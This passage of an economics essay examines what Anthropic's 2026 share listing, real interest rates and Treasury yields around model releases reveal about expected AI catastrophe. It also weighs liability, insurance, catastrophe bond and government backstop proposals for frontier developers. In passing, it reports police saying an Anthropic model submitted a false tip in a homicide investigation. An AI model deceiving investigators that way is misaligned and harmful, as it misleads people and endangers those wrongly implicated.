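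## What share prices and interest rates reveal about AI disasters

Lenders and insurers negotiate terms that give some idea of what they fear, while shareholders mostly pay a price. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory with publicly traded shares. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

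Less than four weeks earlier, Anthropic had warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without the right safeguards. In the full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company attributes this concern to its own people as well as to outside researchers and regulators. Anthropic also concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them. Although long lists of risks are common in such filings, as Jay Ritter of the University of Florida points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, this warning matches what the company's leaders say elsewhere. Nolan reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

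### What the price is compatible with

Buyers could have believed the warning, or dismissed it, and still paid $97 a share. Any of these would explain it:

- They thought a disaster was very unlikely.
- They thought it was fairly likely, but expected enormous profits if it did not happen.
- They counted only their own possible loss, which limited liability caps at the price of the shares.
- They ignored outcomes in which money would be useless to them.

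Suppose buyers want an expected return of 10% a year and plan to hold the shares for ten years without dividends. If they ignore disasters, a price of $1.75 trillion means they expect the company to be worth about $4.5 trillion at the end. If they think there is a 25% chance that a disaster will make the shares worthless first, the same price means they expect the company to be worth about $6 trillion if no disaster happens. That requires growth of 13.2% a year instead of 10%. Nobody can observe which growth rate buyers had in mind, so the price alone doesn't show whether they allowed for a disaster.

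Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. A company's share price therefore doesn't reflect how far the harm from an AI disaster might exceed the company's value.

Even if an AI company's shares traded at a visible discount, the cause might not be fear of a disaster. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because the company, as a public benefit corporation, has to weigh their interests against humanity's. Those investors would be worried that the company would be too careful, but their discount would look the same as one for the risk of a disaster.

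### Why extinction is different

After an ordinary disaster, investors who avoided the company responsible are better off than those who invested in it. Human extinction would make shares, bonds and insurance policies all worthless, so an investor who expects it gains nothing by selling Anthropic's shares and buying government bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, set out the reasoning formally. The price of an asset is

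V = E[M × Y]

where Y is what the asset will pay, M is how much investors today value an extra dollar at that time, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. If everyone is dead, M is zero. Now take two assets that pay on the same date, and let q be the chance of extinction before then. Each price is (1 − q) multiplied by the asset's average value across the outcomes in which people survive. When one price is divided by the other, the (1 − q) cancels.

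If investors came to expect a 20% chance of extinction within ten years, a dollar due in ten years would be worth a fifth less today, no matter who had promised to pay it. Shares would become cheaper relative to bonds only if investors also changed their minds about the outcomes in which people survive.

Extinction risk can affect prices only by leading investors to spend their money while they are alive. If enough of them save less and borrow more, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

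### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, to work out when investors expect AI to transform the world. They start from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth, and σ is how much people care about keeping their consumption steady. The term ρ is how heavily they discount the future, which includes the chance that they will not live to see it. Faster expected growth raises r because people who expect to be rich want to spend some of that money now. A higher chance of extinction also raises r, because it raises ρ.

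In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives an interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30%, which some researchers think AI could bring, gives 31%. They also built a version in which the arrival date of such AI is uncertain, with a yearly chance of arrival that starts at 2% and rises to 4%. If the AI arrives, it has a 15% chance of causing extinction, and otherwise the economy grows by 30% a year.

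| Assumption | Predicted 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 2.8% |
| AI arrives on this timetable and never causes extinction | 5.8% |
| It causes extinction 15% of the time | 5.9% |
| It always causes extinction | 6.3% |

The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The model's rates are too high even without AI, so its estimate of how much AI should have raised them, about three percentage points, is more useful. A 50% chance of AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was decades away or were making a very expensive mistake. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

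In the table's last three rows, the predicted rate rises by only half a percentage point as the chance of extinction goes from zero to 100%. So if real rates jumped to 6%, nobody could tell from that alone whether investors expected to become rich or to die.

Fear of a disaster that most people survive would probably lower interest rates, because people who fear a terrible year tend to save more. Fear of extinction would tend to raise rates, so an investor who worries about both event C and extinction could have little net effect on them.

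The same formula helps explain why share prices are hard to interpret, even as a sign of optimism. In a simple model, a share whose dividend grows at rate g is worth its dividend divided by (r − g). With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, r − g is 1% whether growth is 2% or 30%. The faster dividend growth and the higher interest rate cancel out, so the price does not change. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would double r − g and halve the price, but it would do this to every company's shares.

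### Objections to reading interest rates this way

The effect of extinction risk on interest rates may be too small to notice. If investors accepted a 25% chance of extinction, the top of Amodei's range, and spread it evenly over 30 years, the chance each year would be just under 1%, and 30-year rates would rise by about one percentage point. A 10% chance would raise them by about 0.35 points. The 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022, and Chow and colleagues attribute that rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

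It is also unclear how strongly people react to a change in how long they expect to live. Chow and colleagues cite some good evidence about individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how interest rates respond to a threat to everyone.

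Prices also depend on who is trading. Investors other than the government held about $17 trillion of US Treasury bonds when the essay appeared, so a small group of people worried about AI could not move the price much. Chow and colleagues reply that professional investors would not ignore such a large opportunity. They estimate that if long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, correct bets on Treasury bonds would earn at least $1 trillion.

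That reply works better for a boom than for extinction, because a bet on a boom can pay off when the boom arrives, while a bet on extinction pays off only if other investors become frightened before it happens. Chow and colleagues accept this, but think it matters only if the catastrophe is very fast. A slower catastrophe could still ruin a trader who has to cover losses while waiting for other investors to agree.

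Someone who believes AI may soon cause human extinction could borrow money and spend it now. If they see a 50% chance of extinction within a year and borrow $10 at no interest, due after that year, they expect to repay only $5 on average. They benefit even if nobody else comes to share their belief. But banks limit how much a person can borrow, so a few believers would hardly affect interest rates.

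Other economists doubt that growth has to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth mainly brings products that nobody can buy today, such as new medical treatments, people may prefer to save for them. Rates also depend on who gets the money. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that richer households would control more AI labour, and finds that one-year rates would rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the resulting competition for wealth. In a later Maresca model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Because Maresca's models give opposite results under different assumptions, low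 interest rates are weak evidence about what investors expect from AI.

### Bond yields around new models

Andrews and Farboodi asked the narrower question of whether investors react to AI news at all. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. They preferred bonds to shares because news about a company's profits can also move its share price.

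Yields fell around the release of AI models, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect) was 0.039. In the 30-day window it was 0.132, which is not significant by the usual standards.

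On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, the forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13 others. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases, with a corrected p-value of 0.007 in the shorter window, but did not change significantly around the other 13.

The result holds when any single release is removed, though removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi, limited to releases in 2023 and 2024, found an effect in the same direction. The main weakness is that the releases are close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so an average trading day that year fell inside nearly four of the 30-day windows. The regression is meant to separate the overlapping effects, but this requires assuming that every release has a similar effect.

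If the reaction is real, it is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of each. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an economy so rich that nobody needs to save.

The second reading is hard to believe. Over 30 releases, it implies that the yearly chance of extinction or utopia fell by a total of 2.93 percentage points. Investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, which implies at least a 59% chance within 30 years. By the Ramsey rule, that starting chance would also have contributed at least 2.93 percentage points to the real interest rate, which was only 1.6% in late 2022.

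Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence against the extinction explanation. They compared ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability cannot alter the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for maturities of nine years or more, possibly because investors expected less inflation.

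Several economists have offered explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields:

- In Maresca's later model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares. Those who mainly hold bonds expect to be poorer, so they save more.
- Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes rich households richer, and that they save much of the gain.
- Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean bad news for growth. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

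The price of insurance against an American government default barely moved around the releases, which is some evidence against the last of these explanations. None of them obviously explains why yields fell after encouraging releases but did not rise after disappointing ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds another puzzle, because it finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

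Lenders to large companies did not seem alarmed by fast progress. Credit spreads on investment-grade corporate bonds widened around the disappointing releases and narrowed slightly, though not significantly, around the encouraging ones. If lenders had mainly feared an AI disaster, spreads should have moved the other way. However, companies of all kinds issue these bonds, so this is only indirect evidence about lending to AI developers.

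### Buying AI shares out of fear

High prices for AI shares might even be a sign of worry. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that could lose much of its income to AI. In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves the household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. The leap also makes AI companies' dividends jump. Because the shares, like fire insurance, pay most when the household most needs money, the household is willing to pay extra for them.

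| Yearly chance of a leap | Chance that a leap causes extinction | Price per dollar of dividends, AI shares | Price per dollar of dividends, other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 1% | 0% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1% | 20% | $20.50 | $12.00 |

If a leap in AI has a 1% chance each year, AI shares cost twice as much as others for the same dividend. If one leap in five would cause extinction, AI shares cost only 1.7 times as much, because extinction removes some of the outcomes in which they would have paid the most. Extinction risk does change relative prices here, but an outsider could not tell that it was the cause, because the premium would also shrink if people became less worried about their jobs.

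AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen says in the preface that one proposition is incorrect as written, but it concerns whether households would want to block AI, not the prices above. A greater limitation is that the prices follow from assumed numbers. Technology shares have risen faster than the wider market since 2015, which fits the model, but faster profit growth would also explain this.

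### Share prices after safety incidents

A more direct approach would be an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return it would normally have earned:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

R is the share's return that day and Rₘ is the market's. Researchers estimate α and β from the share's earlier behaviour. Chow and colleagues note that after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, investors seem to have singled out the responsible contractor's shares before any definitive information was public. During the Cuban missile crisis, shares did worse if the company was headquartered in a city that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit.

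No sound study of this kind seems to exist yet for AI safety incidents or regulatory action in 2025 and 2026. Few suitable shares were available for most of that time. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026, but Anthropic did not list its shares until four months later. Alphabet and Microsoft traded throughout, but they earn most of their money from other products. The closest test is by Andrews and Farboodi, who found that the S&P 500 index and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia mostly behaved the same around model releases as around random dates. Their test covered releases rather than accidents, so it is weak evidence of how investors would react to an accident.

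Such a study would also struggle to detect fear of a catastrophe. Suppose an incident convinces the example company's shareholders that the yearly chance of event C is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Their expected loss rises by $0.4bn a year. Even over 20 years, without discounting, that comes to $8bn, or 2% of the value of their shares. By comparison, Anthropic's shares fell by 13% between the opening and the close of their first day. If ordinary daily movements had a standard deviation of 3%, researchers would need about nine similar incidents to distinguish an average fall of 2% from those movements.

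A larger fall in a company's share price would be easier to find but harder to interpret, because investors might expect lost customers, fines or new restrictions. Its shares could even rise after regulators acted if investors thought the new rules would hurt smaller rivals more.

### Shareholders who own everything else

The shareholders in the worked example own shares only in the developer, but most large investors own a little of almost every company, often through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list. If an AI disaster damaged hospitals, banks and factories, these investors would lose money on their shares in those companies as well.

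Suppose half of event C's $5 trillion of harm falls on other listed companies. They would recover just under ten cents on the dollar from the bankrupt developer, so their shareholders would lose about $2.25 trillion. The last column of the table again assumes that each $100m of yearly spending halves the remaining chance of event C.

| Whose losses count | Loss in event C ($bn) | Yearly value of ruling it out ($bn) | Preferred safety spending ($m a year) |
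|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of the developer only | 400 | 0.40 | 147 |
| Owners of every listed company | 2,650 | 2.65 | 420 |
| Society | 5,000 | 5.00 | 512 |

Diversified owners would want nearly as much safety spending as society does. If half of event B's harm fell on listed companies too, the release that earns the developer $4bn a year would cost these owners an expected $4.9bn a year. They would therefore oppose it unless the other companies gained at least $0.9bn a year from using the new model. They also have less reason to favour a race. In the earlier example of a developer in second place, dropping precautions gained it $80bn on average and cost the leader $160bn, so an investor with equal stakes in both would vote against it.

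The developer's share price need not reflect any of this. A share is a claim on one company's profits, and damage to a hospital chain does not reduce the developer's profits unless a court makes the developer pay. An investor who owns shares in both companies would still be exposed to the hospital chain's losses after selling the developer's shares. The developer's share price might be slightly lower because diversified investors dislike shares that would crash along with everything else, but the same discount would apply if the developer had not caused the crash.

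Shareholder votes are different because they can change what the developer does. Raising its safety spending from $147m to $420m a year would cost its own shareholders about $150m a year, after allowing for the lower risk, and save other companies' shareholders about $690m. The cost is less than 0.04% of the value of the developer's shares, too little to notice in the share price.

Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia University, has made a general case for using votes this way, which he calls "systematic stewardship". Diversification protects investors from one company's bad luck, but not from risks to the whole market. Gordon therefore wants index-fund managers to concentrate on market-wide risks, such as climate change and financial crises, instead of trying to improve companies one at a time. The same argument would apply to an AI catastrophe.

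Fund managers may not find the effort worthwhile. Suppose a manager holds 5% of every listed company and charges clients 0.05% of their assets a year. Ruling out event C would save those clients about $130m a year but add only about $65,000 to the manager's annual fees, too little to employ one AI safety specialist. Diversified investors also own shares in chipmakers and other businesses that profit from AI, so some might vote for faster development. Investors who pressed several competing developers to slow down together could also face challenges under competition law.

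The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock raise the different objection that company law generally expects directors to serve their own company, so they may not be free to sacrifice its profits to benefit shareholders' other investments. This objection is weaker for Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation.

Diversified investors would also need enough votes. The shares in Anthropic's public offering were only about 5% of the company. Anthropic was not yet in the S&P 500 when it listed, so funds that track that index had no reason to own its shares.

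## Proposals to make investors and insurers bear more of the loss

Most proposals for closing the gap between the victims' losses and everyone else's would either have someone with more money pay the victims or charge the developer for the risk in advance. The table applies seven of these proposals to the example company. For comparison, ruling out event C is worth $5bn a year to society.

| Rule | Victims' unpaid loss in event B ($bn) | Victims' unpaid loss in event C ($bn) | Value to shareholders of ruling out event C ($bn a year) |
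|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | 40.1 | 4,509 | 0.40 |
| Compulsory $2bn insurance policy | 39.2 | 4,508 | 0.40 |
| $500m catastrophe bond | 39.7 | 4,508 | 0.40 |
| Four similar rivals pay the shortfall | 0 | 2,672 | 0.40 |
| Victims paid before lenders | 0 | 4,499 | 0.40 |
| Shareholders liable without limit | 0 | 0 | 4.91 |
| Government pays and charges for the risk | 0 | 0 | 4.91 |
| Government pays above a $20bn industry pool | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

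The zeros for event C are correct only if shareholders or the government could pay $4.5 trillion. Two other proposals, paying executives partly in debt and punishing near misses, would not directly change what victims of events B and C receive.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout wants the law to require a few frontier developers to carry insurance against named catastrophes, with coverage limits of about $2bn or more. Policies could not exclude biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or failures of widely used AI agents. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and could not be a captive owned by the developer.

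Trout contrasts this with a mandate requiring many AI businesses to carry about $100m of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers instead.

A $2bn policy would do little to compensate victims in event B, where it would reduce their unpaid loss by about $0.8bn. The argument for it is that an insurer with $2bn at stake would work to prevent losses. An insurer that covered five companies like the example company would expect claims of $260m a year, enough to justify spending a good deal on inspections and shared safety research. Most of those expected claims would come from event A, though, as they do with the $1bn policy.

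The main objection is that nobody would sell the policies. Trout expects the market to fail well below $2bn, and proposes that developers form a mutual to insure one another. The McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of American antitrust law, so Trout suggests the government might only need to signal that it would not challenge the arrangement. If developers refused, the government could make insurers offer cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the ordinary market won't take. The pool would charge higher premiums than a mutual and would probably do less to prevent accidents.

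Trout thinks a mutual would be independent enough because no single member would control its board. This reason is less reassuring with only five members, because each might want lenient treatment later.

Insurers might also lobby against wider liability once they had to pay for it. Trout replies that a study of American tort reforms found surprisingly little sign that insurers had influenced them, and that courts tend to award more damages against insured defendants. Trout is less sure how to answer the worry that private inspection would discourage governments from building their own expertise.

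An earlier version of the proposal, which Trout published in 2024, would also have made the developer alone liable for a catastrophe, whether or not it had been careless, up to a cap. Trout wanted the cap set well above what the developer could pay, but thought that raising it far beyond about $200bn would shrink the industry without making it more careful.

A $200bn cap is too low for the example company. It would halve what shareholders lose in events B and C, and with it their incentive to prevent them. It would also raise the uncompensated losses of event B's victims from $40bn to $250bn. Trout's reasoning therefore implies that the cap should rise with the developer's value.

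### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI:

1. A developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the bondholders a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium.
3. If a defined disaster occurs, the separate company pays out some or all of the money and the bondholders lose it.
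4. Otherwise, the bondholders get their principal back when the bond matures.

The definition of the disaster, called the trigger, is the hardest part to get right. A court award of damages is an accurate trigger but a slow one. A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources without permission, allows quick payment but may be a poor sign of harm. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry avoids arguments about blame but gives each developer less reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining the first two, so that a measurable failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

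The likely buyers of AI catastrophe bonds are hedge funds and the specialist funds that already hold hurricane bonds. Hurricane bonds appeal to them because a storm rarely moves the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so buyers would lose money on their bonds and their shares at the same time. Some might offset this by betting against technology companies.

AI Frontiers assumes that bondholders would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want an additional four to six times that amount for taking the risk, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. At that rate, payments of $10m a year from each of five developers would support $350m to $500m of cover. AI Frontiers says the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years.

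Such a bond could not cover all of event B at a sensible price, because investors must set aside a dollar for every dollar of cover. By the same formula, with a multiple of five, a bond that size would cost the example company about $17bn a year, more than twice the harm expected from all three events.

The developer would have an incentive to be careful because the coupon would carry a surcharge tied to an independent index of the developer's safety practices. Even if a poor score added four percentage points to the coupon, a developer with $100m of cover would pay only $4m more a year.

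The price of a catastrophe bond might be more useful than the insurance it provides. The bond loses its principal only if the catastrophe it covers happens, whereas a developer's share price moves for many reasons. If the coupon on new bonds rose from 12% to 18% and investors still wanted the same multiple of their expected loss, they would think a payout 50% more likely than before. The level of the coupon is harder to interpret than a change in it. A 12% coupon implies a yearly expected loss of 4% if investors want an extra return of twice the expected loss, but only 1.7% if they want six times. Neither bond prices nor share prices would measure the risk of extinction.

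AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But buyers might equally have stayed away because they could not understand what they were being offered. Another AI Frontiers article, *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, objects that bond investors rely on past losses, which hardly exist for AI. To address this, the bond proposal would start small while outside auditors develop the safety index.

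A variant called the AI risk bond covers misbehaviour by today's systems and lets each developer write its own trigger, because outsiders can't foresee every way a model might fail. Auditors would rate the developer, and investors would supposedly demand a higher yield if the trigger was weak. They might well do so if it was vague, but a very narrow trigger makes them less likely to lose their money. The market could therefore reward a developer for selling a bond that almost never paid victims.

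### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay any damages the responsible company could not. The proposal is modeled on the state funds that pay policyholders when an American insurer fails. Each rival's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

Suppose the example company has four rivals, each the same size and equally risky. In event B, each rival would pay about $10bn, and the victims would recover everything. In event C, each would owe $1.13 trillion. All four would go bankrupt, their own lenders would lose most of their money, and victims would still be $2.67 trillion short.

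The company that caused the disaster would have no new reason to be careful, but its rivals would have a strong reason to watch it. Preventing event B at that company would be worth $50m a year to each rival's shareholders, and preventing event C would be worth $400m. If the five companies could agree on safety spending, ruling out event C at one of them would be worth $2bn a year to their combined shareholders. On the earlier assumption about how well safety spending works, those shareholders would want that company to spend $379m a year on preventing event C, compared with the $147m its own shareholders would choose.

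Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps insure one another, and suggests an antitrust exemption to allow this. His proposal addresses the race between developers more directly than most of the others do.

Friedman focuses most on the objection that a developer would take more risk if its rivals had to pay for its mistakes. The simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, so it still loses everything first. Friedman is unsure about this because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to a breakthrough in safety, or hand its staff and assets to someone less scrupulous. If rivals had to pay sooner, the responsible company could repay them over time.

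A harder problem is that careful developers could go bankrupt because of a careless one. With five similar companies, the yearly chance that an event C at any of them wipes out a given company's shareholders rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%, and that company's own precautions can reduce only a fifth of this risk. Charging riskier companies more helps in event B but not in event C, where even a developer charged half the usual portion of the loss would owe more than its stock is worth. Limiting each rival's payment would prevent these bankruptcies, but victims would receive less compensation.

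### Changes to company and bankruptcy law

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should pay the tort damages their company cannot, each in proportion to their holding. Bondholders and suppliers, who chose to deal with the company, would still have no claim on shareholders' own money.

In event B, someone who had invested $10,000 in the example company would lose that money and owe about $1,000 more. In event C, they would owe about $113,000. Shareholders as a group would then have almost as much reason as society to prevent event C.

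Many shareholders could not pay, and some would be abroad, where collecting the money would be slow and expensive. Investors whom courts could not reach might buy up the riskiest shares. The proportional rule partly addresses this problem, because no shareholder has to cover another's unpaid share, so a rich investor has less to fear from owning a few shares. Hansmann and Kraakman also wanted to hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers first learned that claims were likely, which would make it harder to escape liability by selling. Even if courts recovered only a tenth of what shareholders owed in event C, the rule would make preventing that event worth $0.85bn a year to shareholders, about twice as much as under limited liability.

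A less drastic change would be to pay accident victims before lenders. In event B the victims would recover everything, and the lenders' loss would rise from $8.9bn to $49bn. Preventing event B would then be worth $245m a year to the lenders, up from $45m. In event C the victims would gain less than $10bn.

Lenders would charge more. Their break-even spread on the example company's debt would rise from 13 basis points to about 35, or about $215m more a year. Supporters would reply that this increase is intended, because the company would start paying for a risk that victims now bear without being paid for it. Lenders could avoid the rule by taking security, so it would have to put victims ahead of secured lenders too. Even then, it would not cover chips that the developer only rents.

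A third proposal is to change how executives are paid. *Inside Debt* (Alex Edmans and Qi Liu, 2011) argued that they should receive part of their pay as a claim that ranks with the company's debt, such as an unsecured pension. The founder in the earlier example, who owns 2% of the shares, gains slightly from racing. If the founder also held more than $400m of the company's debt, they would gain more from being careful.

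Edmans and Liu prefer giving managers debt to paying them a bonus for avoiding bankruptcy, because the value of debt also depends on how much is left if the company fails. A founder with 2% of the debt would lose $179m on it in event B and $1.8bn in event C. Unlike someone who held only shares, the founder would therefore have a personal reason to contain event B before it became event C.

The weakness is that the founder would be protecting lenders, whose interests only partly overlap with the public's. Edmans and Liu also concluded that executives should usually hold a larger share of the company's equity than of its debt, because holding too much debt would discourage them from building the business. A founder could follow that advice and still hold enough debt to change their decision about racing.

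### Damages for near misses

Some AI disasters could be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts charge for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages when something smaller goes wrong. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

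Event A can serve as the near miss. The harm from event C that nobody pays for comes to $4.51bn a year on average, and event A has a 2% chance each year. The punitive award would therefore have to be

$4.51bn / 0.02 ≈ $225bn

on top of the $10bn in ordinary damages. The example company could just about pay that. If event A had only a 1% chance, the award would have to be $451bn, more than the shares are worth, and the original problem would return.

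Such an award might not survive an appeal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution, and this one would be more than 22 times those damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also doubts that courts could estimate how closely a small accident is related to a catastrophe. If their estimates were erratic, a developer might gain more from hiring good lawyers than from improving its safety.

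A developer could also reduce near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. If it halved the chance of event A and did nothing about event C, its expected punitive damages would fall by $2.25bn a year. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Weil would base the award largely on whether precautions against the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. A developer might then owe huge punitive damages if its badly secured model helped a poisoner, but would owe none for a faulty medical summary.

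That refinement would require still more of the courts, and, as Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, it can't help with a catastrophe that comes without warning. The notice for a February 2026 talk at Harvard College (2026) describes a framework in which Weil adds strict liability and compulsory insurance to punitive damages, with higher insurance limits for more dangerous models.

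### The government as last payer

The United States has shared out the cost of a possible nuclear accident since 1957, under the Price-Anderson Act. The payments come in layers:

1. The plant's owner buys $500m of private insurance for each site, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the federal nuclear regulator. The American Nuclear Society notes that the requirement was $450m until January 2024.
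2. If that runs out, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to $158m for each reactor, or about $15bn in total.
3. If claims still exceed the money available, they pay up to 5% more, or about $7.9m for each reactor. This brings the total to just over $16bn.
4. Beyond that, the NRC says, Congress has to decide whether further relief is needed.

The second layer works like Friedman's proposal, but with a limit on what each rival pays. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a yearly limit of $24.7m per reactor, so the owners could take more than six years to pay their full share. The Act doesn't specify where any money from Congress would come from.

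Price-Anderson also limits the industry's liability, because Congress wanted to encourage investment. A $16bn fund would cover all of event A, but less than 4% of event B and about 0.3% of event C.

CSIS recommends a similar arrangement for AI. It takes its figures from AIUC's July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which outlines about $500m of private cover, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, with the government paying only for losses above that. One scenario in the report has direct losses of about $100bn, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, so the government would still pay for most of the loss. People from AIUC, Anthropic, OpenAI and established insurers helped write the report.

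CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but wait for data on AI incidents before setting the terms. The law would have to define which failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Otherwise, CSIS expects years of lawsuits like Merck's over NotPetya.

Any limit on liability subsidises risk if the developer pays nothing beyond it. Suppose five developers shared a $20bn fund equally and owed nothing more. In event B, the example company's shareholders would lose about $4bn instead of $400bn. Preventing event B would be worth $20m a year to them instead of $2bn, and preventing event C would be worth $4m instead of $400m. The company might still lose customers or face new restrictions, but the law would have removed almost all of its liability.

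A developer that expects the government to pay for a disaster may take more risk, whether or not one happens. CSIS overlooks this when it argues that the backstop would cost nothing if AI turns out to be insurable, because it would never pay. Yet CSIS also reports evidence that the federal terrorism backstop, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, has worked as a subsidy and weakened incentives. Having the government pay only after industry money runs out helps with smaller losses. For events B and C, the government's ability to recover its payments from the developer matters most. If it could take everything the company had, shareholders would have as much to lose as they do now.

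In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks*, Trout answers the subsidy objection by arguing that governments already insure AI developers for free, because they can't credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. Trout proposes that governments charge developers a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing power, and cover losses too large for private insurers.

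For the example company, an accurate fee would be $4.71bn a year, equal to the harm that victims now bear. If the fee fell whenever the risk did, preventing event C would be worth $4.91bn a year to shareholders, the same as under unlimited liability, and nobody would have to pursue them for damages. The fee would also make shareholders lose money on the $4bn-a-year release discussed earlier, unless the company could charge users more.

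The difficulty is setting the fee. Trout suggests surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. In theory, they can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. Since developers would want a low fee, Trout would exclude a company's own answers when setting its fee and have independent experts make up most of the panel.

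The method rewards experts for giving their honest opinions, but those opinions may still be wrong. If the experts put the chance of event C at half its true level, the company would pay about $2.3bn a year too little, and nobody would find out until the disaster happened. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, and so did not reward careful operation. Trout's proposed fee could have the same flaw. The sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on the answers would discourage large training runs, but it would reward a careful developer only if the survey also asked about each company's precautions.

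Trout would spend the money from the fee on safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they liked, and the government would add more to those with many contributors. Even if the government could never pay for the worst outcomes, the fee would work as a tax on causing them.

### Laws and bills in 2026

None of the American laws and bills described in CSIS's 2026 study adopts any of these proposals. They mostly require developers to report incidents and submit to audits, as Illinois now does, or offer legal protection to those that pass an inspection.

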